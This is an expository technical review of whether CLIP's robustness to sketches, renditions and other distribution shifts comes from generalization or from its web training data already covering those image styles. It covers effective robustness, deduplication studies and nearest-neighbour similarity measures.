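# Train–test similarity and domain contamination as explanations for the robustness of web-scale models

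## CLIP's robustness and two explanations for it

Image classifiers usually do worse on pictures unlike the ones they learned from. A network that learned what dogs look like from photographs may fail on a pencil drawing of a dog. Researchers call such a difference between training and test data a distribution shift, and a model that stays accurate despite the shift is called robust. For several years the standard training set was ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and models trained on it lost much of their accuracy on sketches, paintings and oddly placed objects. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web and lost far less accuracy on these pictures. CLIP may have learned to recognise objects in kinds of picture it had never seen, or its training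 data may already have contained those kinds of picture, in which case the tests no longer measured robustness to distribution shift as intended.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives a position in a shared space, so the distance between an image and a sentence can be measured. Radford, Kim and colleagues collected the training data by searching public web sources for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 queries. They kept up to 20,000 image–text pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

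Training works on batches of N pairs, with N set to 32,768. The two networks embed every image and every caption in the batch, and the training program computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) for all N × N combinations. Only N of these combinations are real pairs. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. The probability that CLIP gives to caption $j$ as the partner of image $i$ is then

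$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_k / \tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Training raises the probability of the true caption for each image and, by the same formula with the roles swapped, of the true image for each caption. Nobody labels anything by hand.

CLIP classifies images using the same matching. For a test with the classes "dog", "cat" and "lighthouse", it embeds the sentences "A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a cat." and so on, embeds the test image, and picks the class whose sentence lies closest. Using this sentence template instead of bare class names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional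 network trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet examples.

This is called zero-shot classification. In computer vision, "zero-shot" had usually meant recognising categories of object that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues state that they use the term more loosely, for datasets from which the model received no training examples. A model can therefore be zero-shot on a test of sketches even if it trained on millions of other sketches.

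OpenAI never released its 400 million image-text pairs, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, and most outside work relies on an open substitute from LAION, a community project. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built this substitute by collecting every image with alt-text (the description a web page attaches to an image) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped very short texts and very small files, then used OpenAI's CLIP to remove pairs whose image and text had a cosine similarity below 0.3. This left 413 million pairs. The public release contains links and metadata, so the dataset shrinks as links stop working.

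When Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) downloaded LAION-400M for *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem From High Train-Test Similarity?*, 377 million images remained. They removed exact copies, near-copies and images with almost the same content, leaving the 199 million images that make up LAION-200M. A CLIP model trained on this smaller set scores 62.12% on ImageNet's own test images, only slightly below the 62.94% for one trained on the full set. The smaller set also makes retraining more practical, which matters because nearly every experiment on this question changes the training data and trains CLIP again from scratch. Training a small CLIP model takes several days on eight graphics processors.

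### The test sets and what "out of distribution" meant

ImageNet's validation set (ImageNet-Val) has 50,000 photographs similar to its training images. Other groups later built harder test sets that share classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and positions, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-A has photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

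Two further test sets use sketches and other renditions instead of photographs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, made ImageNet-Sketch, which has the same categories as ImageNet-Val and about as many images, all in the style of hand-drawn sketches. They suspected that networks were relying on colour, texture and background. In their example, people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can score well by recognising the water. Sketches remove most of these cues. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, extended the idea with ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. They searched mainly Flickr with phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", had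 paid annotators select the images that showed the right class, and had graduate students check the selection.

DomainNet came from the field of domain adaptation, which studies how to transfer a model from one style of image to another. In *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) collected about 0.6 million images of 345 everyday categories in six domains: real (mostly photographs), clipart, infograph, painting, sketch and quickdraw. The quickdraw images are drawings by players of the online game *Quick, Draw!*. For the other five domains, the researchers entered the category and domain into image search engines (e.g. "aeroplane painting"), and 20 annotators removed images that didn't match.

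Sketches and paintings were new to a model trained on ImageNet because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, ImageNet's annotators were instructed to include "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." This made ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R out of distribution for such a model. Whether a test set is out of distribution depends on the training set, but these test sets kept the label when models were trained on web data, which has no rule against drawings. ImageNet-R and DomainNet even took their images from the web using ordinary search engines, so they drew on roughly the same sources as a web crawl.

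*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) applied a strict automatic classifier to both training sets and found that renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The LAION-200M share is about 16 million images, or some twelve times the whole of ImageNet. A similar comparison is harder to make for ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, because it is hard to say which web photographs would count as the same kind.

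### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Comparing models by raw accuracy on a shifted test set can be misleading. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a made-up example in which one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first. Its higher score on the shifted test owes more to being a better classifier in general than to any special resistance to the shift.

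Their remedy starts from a regularity. They plotted the ordinary accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models against their accuracy on a shifted set and, after rescaling both axes, found that the points lie close to a straight line. The rescaling replaces an accuracy $x$ with its logit, $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For ImageNet-V2 the fit is almost perfect. The line gives a baseline $\beta(x)$: the accuracy on the shifted set that one would expect from an ImageNet-trained model with ordinary accuracy $x$. With $\text{acc}_1$ for ordinary accuracy and $\text{acc}_2$ for accuracy on the shifted set, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

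$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

A standard model lies on the line, so its effective robustness is about zero. Effective robustness therefore depends on the reference models as well as the model being tested, and here the reference models were all trained on ImageNet. A positive value means that a model is more robust than ImageNet training would have made it, but it doesn't show why.

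Before CLIP, almost nothing moved models off the line. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, many of them designed to be robust, and found that only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts. On ImageNet-V2 it helped only slightly, reducing the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points in the best case. More data was not enough by itself, since one network trained on 300 million images came out slightly below the line.

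### How large CLIP's advantage is

The 2023 paper by Mayilvahanan and colleagues compares an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, with two versions of ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model. OpenAI trained one version on its private data, and the other was trained on LAION-400M. The last three columns give the percentage of images each model classifies correctly.

| Test set | Images | ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | CLIP (OpenAI data) | CLIP (LAION-400M) |
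|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 50,000 | 77.21 | 63.38 | 62.94 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 65.56 | 55.96 | 55.14 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 36.63 | 44.14 | 43.94 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 4.47 | 31.44 | 21.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 39.81 | 69.24 | 73.48 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 27.58 | 42.32 | 49.39 |

OpenAI's CLIP is almost 14 points less accurate than the ResNet on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-Val, but almost 15 points more accurate on the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. From the first dataset to the second, the ResNet's accuracy falls by about 50 points and CLIP's by 21.

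The contrast is starker when measured by effective robustness. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the trend line for ImageNet-trained models predicts roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with 68.34% on ImageNet-Val. OpenAI's small CLIP scores lower than 68.34% on ImageNet-Val, so its expected score on ImageNet-Sketch is below 14%. It actually scores 42.32%, so its effective robustness is above 28 points.

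Some rows are stronger evidence than others. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 had already failed on, so a close relative of ResNet-50 was bound to score poorly there, and the 27-point lead of OpenAI's CLIP is partly an artefact of how the images were chosen. On ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, CLIP has no lead in raw accuracy. The two rendition sets give the clearest evidence of unusual robustness. The models in the last two columns have the same architecture and nearly the same ordinary accuracy, yet the one trained on LAION is 7 points better on sketches and 10 points worse on ImageNet-A. This fits with later experiments that trace CLIP's robustness mainly to its training data.

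CLIP dates from 2021 and the comparison from 2023, and a ViT-B/32 is not state of the art. Researchers still usually test it because a university group has the resources to retrain it many times.

### Generalization or coverage

One explanation is generalization, meaning that a model trained on hundreds of millions of varied images learns what distinguishes a dog from other things and can apply that knowledge to styles it never saw. Radford and colleagues offered a version of this argument. A model trained on ImageNet can learn shortcuts that work only on ImageNet, such as using the water in the background to identify a sea turtle, whereas a model that never trained on ImageNet cannot learn them. In a footnote, they concede that a zero-shot model can still exploit patterns that its training data shares with the test, and they name CLIP's large and diverse training set and its use of captions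 as other possible causes of the robustness.

The other explanation is coverage, meaning that CLIP recognises sketches because it trained on sketches. In 2020, before CLIP, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that a network trained on a billion Instagram images did better on ImageNet-R, but they did not attribute this to the extra data as such, because Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them. Measurements by Taori and colleagues point the same way. Extra data improved effective robustness very little on ImageNet-V2, but by up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the drop on ImageNet-R is much bigger to begin with, which leaves more room for improvement, and a model trained only on ImageNet photographs and artificially distorted versions of them also gained 11.2 points.

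Removing the matching images from the training data and retraining would help distinguish the two explanations. If coverage explains all of CLIP's advantage, accuracy on sketches should fall to about that of ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on ordinary test images, which for a small CLIP is 14% or less. If generalization explains all of it, accuracy on sketches should change little, apart from the loss that comes with any smaller training set. A result in between would suggest how much of the advantage each explanation accounts for.

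The answer then depends on which images count as matching. Suppose a test image is a pencil sketch of a Labrador. If the same sketch is also in the training data, perhaps cropped or resized, that is sample contamination, because the model has trained on a copy of the test item. Even if that copy is deleted, the training data may still contain hundreds of thousands of pencil sketches of poodles, cats, bicycles and teapots. None of them closely resembles the test image, but from all of them together the model learns what pencil lines look like and how they represent fur or metal. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) call this domain contamination.

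Deleting near-duplicates of test images and deleting the whole domain are different experiments, and the two explanations predict different results only for the second. If accuracy collapsed without the near-duplicates, that would show CLIP had relied on them. If accuracy held up, that would rule out near-duplicates as the main cause, but not coverage in the broader sense, because the other sketches would still be in the training data. Separating coverage from generalization requires removing every sketch, painting and cartoon. That is much harder than finding near-duplicates, because someone must first decide how to classify ambiguous images, such as a photograph of a tattooed arm.

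## Experiments that trace the robustness to the training data

CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in the number of its training images (about 300 times ImageNet's), their source, the use of captions and the training objective. Any of these differences could have made it robust. It may also only have appeared robust because copies of the test images had leaked into its training data.

### The search for copies

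Radford and colleagues trained on all their data and looked for copies of test images afterwards. They had considered deleting the copies before training, but that would have required knowing every future test in advance.

They first compared images using CLIP's own embeddings, but this produced false matches and missed duplicates. Two different soccer balls, or two flowers of one species, had almost identical embeddings because the same description fits both. Two copies of one picture of fur or stripes could have quite different embeddings if different software had resized them. The team therefore trained a separate network on about 30 million images, each paired with an altered version of itself (cropped, stretched, slightly rotated, recompressed or recoloured). The network learned to match each image only to its own altered version.

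For each test set, the researchers inspected the closest matches by eye and chose a similarity threshold. Test images above it formed the "Overlap" group and the rest formed the "Clean" group. Their estimate of the inflation was CLIP's accuracy on the whole test set minus its accuracy on the Clean group. If $s$ is the share of test images in the Overlap group, this equals

$$\text{acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} = s\,(\text{acc}_{\text{overlap}} - \text{acc}_{\text{clean}}),$$

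so a small overlap can't do much damage however easy the copies are. Across 35 test sets the median overlap was 2.2%, and nine sets had none. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on the bird-identification test Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images overlapped. By the formula, CLIP did about 5 points better on the copies than on the rest. Country211, which asks in which country someone took a photo, had the largest overlap at 21.5% but gained only 0.2 points, perhaps because the captions of the copied images often didn't mention the place.

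Far too few test images appear in CLIP's training data to explain its robustness. If CLIP classified every copied image correctly and only half of the others, an overlap of 2.2% would add 1.1 points to its accuracy. The small CLIP model is more than 28 points above the ImageNet trend on sketches. ObjectNet could not contain any copies because its images are newer than CLIP's training data.

Radford and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this check. Nobody can verify how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images, and the overlapping and non-overlapping test images may differ in difficulty. On the video test Kinetics-700, for example, CLIP appeared to do 20 points worse on the overlapping images, but many of these were plain black frames. Other audits also found that copies had little effect on results. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports a more direct experiment, in which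 deleting copies before training removed fewer than 50,000 of about 300 million images and made no drastic difference. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), a search of common web training sets confirmed only 15 copies among 25,417 test images, and dropping them changed average retrieval scores by at most 0.02 points.

The overlap analysis does not test for domain contamination. In a test set of sketches, the Clean images are sketches too, so any benefit from other sketches in the training data raises accuracy on both groups and cancels out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the analysis as not rigorous and attributes CLIP's results on natural shifts partly to similar images in the training data, though its evidence comes from a small subset of that data.

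*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) describes a search for near neighbours of test scans among figures from medical papers. Of 20 matches inspected by eye, at most one was an exact copy, and the other 19 showed the same view of a different patient. Nearly all the inspected matches were therefore cases of domain contamination rather than duplication. Models did not perform consistently better on the flagged scans, but like OpenAI's comparison, this one cannot measure the effect of domain contamination, because the unflagged test images are also medical images.

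Radford and colleagues wrote that CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R probably reflects the amount of creative content in its training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CLIP scored 88%, below the 92.5% of a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels. When they searched CLIP's training data, they found almost nothing resembling the digits. The linear classifier had the advantage of training on MNIST itself, and 88% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, but it is a poor score for a model that reads printed text well. They concluded that CLIP does little about brittle generalization and instead relies on the hope that with enough varied data everything will be "effectively in-distribution".

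### Captions, loss function and size

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its composition, learning from captions, the sentences used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images with their captions.

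Dataset size was the easiest explanation to dismiss. Taori and colleagues, among others, trained models on random fractions of a dataset. Accuracy fell on both ordinary and shifted tests, and the models stayed on the same trend line relating the two. More of the same data makes a model more accurate but does not increase its effective robustness.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed to train two models on the same images, one with captions and one with class labels. No suitable dataset existed, so they built ImageNet-Captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, and an old ImageNet release listed the web address of each image. They used these addresses to recover the original title, description and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. The text includes the class name for 94% of these images. They then trained CLIP and an ordinary classifier on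 the dataset, using the same image network for both.

The classifier learned much faster from the same images, so a fair comparison requires models with similar ordinary accuracy. To match accuracy, the table uses classifiers trained on part of the data. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model trained on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
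|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original captions | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's text network kept fixed | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Classifier, 60% of images | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| CLIP, captions of the form "A photo of a …" | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

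Captions brought no general gain. CLIP is ahead on ObjectNet in the top pair and behind on sketches in every pair. In the third row, the text network came from OpenAI's trained CLIP and had already learned from 400 million captions, yet a new image network trained against it on ImageNet photographs recognised only 5% of sketches. The OpenAI model's ability to recognise sketches therefore did not transfer through the text network.

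These results should be read with caution because scores of 3% or 5% leave little room for differences to appear. ImageNet-Captions also contains almost no drawings, so the experiment shows that captions can't produce robustness when the training images are photographs, but it doesn't test whether they help when the images are more varied.

The paper's next experiment addresses the second worry. It used YFCC-15M, almost 15 million captioned Flickr images, because CLIP does show some effective robustness when trained on them. Fang and colleagues started with an image network trained on these images without text, using SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same image. They then labeled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and fine-tuned the network on them as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged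 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same images with full captions. The classifier had no language network, but its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

The test-time sentences and the loss function also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. Over a hundred variations of the sentences, some padded with random words, changed CLIP's accuracy a lot. A few seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because guessing does not become less accurate under a shift. Models trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses stayed close to the ImageNet trend. One non-contrastive method, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, was somewhat above the trend for reasons the paper does not explain, but it was still much less robust than CLIP.

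That left the composition of the training data as the remaining explanation. The conclusion covers only natural shifts, since Fang and colleagues set aside artificial noise and blur. Robustness to those corruptions can depend on factors unrelated to the training images. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traces the weakness of CLIP models under random pixel noise largely to the constants that rescale pixel values before an image enters the network. Replacing them with another standard set made the models more resistant.

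### Mixing sources of data

If the data are responsible, networks trained on different web data should differ in robustness. Radford and colleagues found an early hint of this when they trained one network on YFCC images, which come from Flickr, and another on an equally large sample of OpenAI's own collection. The two networks had nearly equal averages over all the tests (29.6% and 30.0%), but the YFCC network scored 48.6% on flower species, compared with 21.7% for the other, and 3.8% on car models, compared with 10.9%. They guessed that the YFCC network did better on flowers because Flickr users photograph more of them.

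*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) systematically compared six data sources by training CLIP models separately on 5 to 15 million image–text pairs from each: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (images with alt-text from unspecified web pages), RedCaps (Reddit posts, mostly photographs), the stock-image site Shutterstock, and Wikipedia. Models from all six sources followed the same trend line on ImageNet-V2, but they diverged on other test sets. Shutterstock gave the most robust models on sketches, and RedCaps gave the most robust on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the other three on ImageNet-R.

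This is roughly what the coverage explanation predicts. Stock-image sites sell illustrations, and Reddit users post snapshots of objects in ordinary, untidy surroundings. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't count either kind of image, so the match between the training sources and the test sets is plausible but unconfirmed.

Models trained on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between those of the two sources, so mixing did not combine the strengths of each. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Using all 30 million pairs gave about the same line as the half-and-half mixture of 15 million. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models also gave the mixture's line, so one can predict the effect of adding a source without retraining.

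The researchers use "diluted" to describe the better source's loss of effective robustness, which happens whenever added data help more with ImageNet's photographs than with the shifted test. Adding YFCC to LAION removes no drawings, and accuracy on drawings need not fall. The trend line depends more on the proportions of the mixture than on the number of images.

A small mathematical model in the paper reproduces this behaviour. It has two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and every example is a vector $x = y\theta + \text{noise}$. The direction $\theta$ tells the classes apart and differs between datasets. Let $\theta$ belong to the training data, $\theta_1$ to the ordinary test and $\theta_2$ to the shifted one, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ measure how strongly the signal stands out from the noise in each test. For a linear classifier and large samples,

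$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) \approx \frac{r_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{r_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, rescales accuracies much as the logit does. The amount of training data and the details of the algorithm affect both accuracies equally and cancel out. The slope depends on the training data only through two angles, which say how closely the data's direction agrees with that of each test. Mixing $n_a$ examples from one source with $n_b$ from another gives

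$$\bar\theta = \frac{n_a\theta_a + n_b\theta_b}{n_a+n_b},$$

and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the resulting slope lies between the slopes of the two sources. So a model in which robustness is nothing but similarity between training and test data is enough to produce the straight lines and the interpolation. It is also too simple to represent the rival explanation, because a linear classifier with one direction cannot learn about drawings from cats and apply it to dogs.

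*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models of identical design but different training data and found similar attack success rates on ImageNet-R, between 6.3% and 9.5%. The paper takes this as a sign that artistic shifts test abilities largely independent of the data. This need not contradict the earlier results, because the four datasets are huge, broad web collections, which are much more alike than Reddit photographs and Shutterstock. Models with similar coverage should perform similarly under either explanation.

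### A different yardstick

Effective robustness in all of these results is measured against ImageNet accuracy, which is an odd reference point for a model that never trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) built a second ordinary test from held-out YFCC images, labelled automatically by matching captions to class names. Models trained on YFCC looked more robust on ImageNet-V2 than models trained on ImageNet when ImageNet accuracy was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when YFCC accuracy was the reference. Each group looks more robust when the reference test comes from the other group's training source, because lower accuracy on that test lowers the accuracy expected on the shifted set.

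Their remedy is to use both references. In place of a line, they fit a plane that predicts shifted accuracy from two ordinary accuracies $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b.$$

Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the prediction. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for 14 small CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION pairs, and for larger LAION models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The second reference test consists of held-out LAION images.

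| Test set | Small models, ImageNet only | Small models, ImageNet and LAION | OpenCLIP, ImageNet only | OpenCLIP, ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 4.70 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 | 22.59 | 1.30 |

On average, the advantage disappears. For YFCC models it shrinks from 2.59 points to 0.77. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models used without further training have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

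The near-zero averages for the small models are weaker evidence than they appear, because the plane was fitted partly to those models. The OpenCLIP models were not used in the fit, so they provide a better test. Their 39-point advantage on sketches disappears, but about 7 points remain on ImageNet-R. It is unclear whether these reflect real robustness or an error from extending the plane to models much more accurate than the small CLIP models used to fit it. The method can't settle the question for OpenAI's original CLIP either, because it requires a sample of the training data, which is unavailable.

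Adding accuracy on held-out LAION images as a second reference does not change raw accuracy, so a web-trained CLIP still recognises far more sketches than an ImageNet model does. But one can predict a model's accuracy on sketches from its accuracy on LAION's own images. Those images include drawings, so coverage would produce this result, but so would generalization. A model that had learned unusually good concepts from LAION's photographs would also score well on held-out LAION images, and the second reference would account for that advantage too. Shi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the shifted test sets are still out of distribution for models trained on web data.

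### Which property of the data

The term "training distribution" covers everything about a dataset except its size. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" distribution, but they do not measure diversity, and replacing ImageNet with YFCC or LAION changes many properties at once. A web crawl has more near-copies of test images than ImageNet does, more drawings of the tested classes, and more drawings of everything else. It also has photographs of far more than 1,000 kinds of things, taken from more angles and in more settings.

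The six-source comparison gives the only real hint about which of these matters. RedCaps has 12 million varied pairs, mostly photographs, and produced the most robust models on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs, but not on ImageNet-R, which includes drawings. This suggests that training on drawings improves robustness on drawings, and that the relevant property of the training data differs between tests. The evidence is weak because RedCaps probably contains fewer drawings than LAION but also differs from it in subjects and captions.

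## Defining and measuring how similar training and test data are

CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, but training data can resemble test data in many ways, from including a copy of a test file to including a caption that contains the right word. Each kind of similarity requires a different search of the training set, and these searches lead to different conclusions about whether the same test images are new to the model.

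### What it takes for a test image to count as seen

Suppose again that the test image is a pencil sketch of a Labrador. In the strictest sense, a model has seen it only if the same picture is in the training set. A perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image's coarse pattern of light and dark, finds such copies even after someone has rescaled or recompressed them. *MONET* (2026), which describes how a large open image dataset was built, reports that the hash becomes unreliable when the picture is flipped, cropped or recoloured. It caught those near-copies with a network designed to detect altered copies.

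The training set may contain no copy of a test image, such as a pencil sketch of a Labrador, but many other pencil sketches of Labradors. Or it may contain pencil sketches of poodles and teapots and only photographs of Labradors, so that the style and the class are familiar but their combination is new. Under the loosest definition, training and test data are similar if the training captions mention the concept, whatever the images look like. Even this kind of similarity has some bearing on accuracy. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) cite work by Udandarao and colleagues showing that zero-shot accuracy correlates with how often a concept appears in the training data.

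Whether ImageNet-Sketch is new to a model trained on LAION depends on whether similarity is judged by near-copies or by style. About 97% of its sketches have no detected near-copy in LAION-400M, but their style is not new, since even the de-duplicated LAION-200M contains at least 16 million renditions. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the LAION images that resembled a test image more closely than anything in ImageNet does. The following year, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were still renditions. The claim that CLIP generalizes out of distribution therefore means little without specifying whether the training data lacked near-copies of the test images or lacked their style altogether.

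### Nearest-neighbour similarity

The 2023 paper by Mayilvahanan and colleagues measures resemblance with CLIP itself. The researchers pass every training and test image through the image network of a trained CLIP model, ViT-B/16+, and ignore the captions. They then compute the cosine similarity between the embedding $e(t)$ of a test image $t$ and the embedding $e(x)$ of a training image $x$:

$$s(t,x) = \frac{e(t)\cdot e(x)}{\lVert e(t)\rVert\,\lVert e(x)\rVert}.$$

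The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value of 1 means that the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. For each test image they keep only the largest value over the whole training set $D$:

$$s(t) = \max_{x \in D} s(t,x).$$

This is the nearest-neighbour similarity of $t$. If a training set had three images, with similarities of 0.41, 0.62 and 0.77 to the Labrador sketch, the sketch's nearest-neighbour similarity would be 0.77.

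Repeating the calculation for every image in a test set $T$ gives the set

$$S(D,T) = \{\, s(t) : t \in T \,\},$$

which the paper calls the similarity gap. The name is a little confusing, since high values in this set mean that the training and test data are close. One can also turn the maximum round and give each training image its similarity to the closest test image, which is useful for choosing images to delete.

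Because $s(t)$ uses only the maximum similarity, adding images to a training set can raise it but never lower it. Larger training sets therefore tend to score as more similar to any test set, whatever their collectors intended. $s(t)$ also doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. One sketch of a Labrador gives the same value as ten thousand equally similar ones, although a network presumably learns much more from the ten thousand.

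Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared how close the images in LAION-400M and ImageNet's training set are to those in several test sets. Images in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R generally have closer neighbours in LAION, while those in ImageNet-Val have closer neighbours in ImageNet. Accuracy follows the same pattern, with LAION-trained CLIP beating ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R but losing on ImageNet-Val. For ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the two training sets don't differ significantly in similarity, yet LAION-trained CLIP is still 7 points ahead of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 on ObjectNet. Either something other than similarity explains that lead, or the measure misses the kind of similarity that matters there.

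### Counting near-copies

Mayilvahanan and colleagues use the same embeddings to find near-duplicates, counting a test image as duplicated if some training image lies within a distance of 0.05 of it. They took this rule from SemDeDup, a method for removing duplicates from web datasets. In the notation of *VL-Dedup* (2026), SemDeDup marks two images as duplicates when their cosine similarity is at least $1-\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ gives a cut-off of 0.95. The last two columns give the number of test images with at least one near-duplicate in each training set.

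| Test set | Images | In ImageNet's training set | In LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |

About 3% of the sketches have a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. The order reverses for ImageNet's validation photographs, with 2.7% duplicated in ImageNet's training set and 0.14% in LAION. So sample contamination is not unique to web data, and by this count the ordinary ImageNet test slightly favours ImageNet-trained models.

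These numbers depend on the detector. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) used a different embedding on the same pair of ImageNet sets and found 890 duplicated validation images instead of 1,336. The cut-off $\varepsilon$ is also a matter of judgement. *VL-Dedup* tuned it on its own data and arrived at 0.005, ten times stricter than 0.05.

CLIP is a poor copy detector. Radford and colleagues had already abandoned its embeddings for this purpose because of false matches and missed copies. *DataComp* (2023) tested a small CLIP model on a public copy-detection challenge. With a cut-off of 0.96, 90% of the pairs it flagged were real copies, but it found only 2% of all copies. A network built for the task found 80% at the same precision. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025) reports that, in a collection of Southeast Asian images, 33% of the pairs CLIP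 flagged were true duplicates, compared with 59% for SigLIP, a related image-text model.

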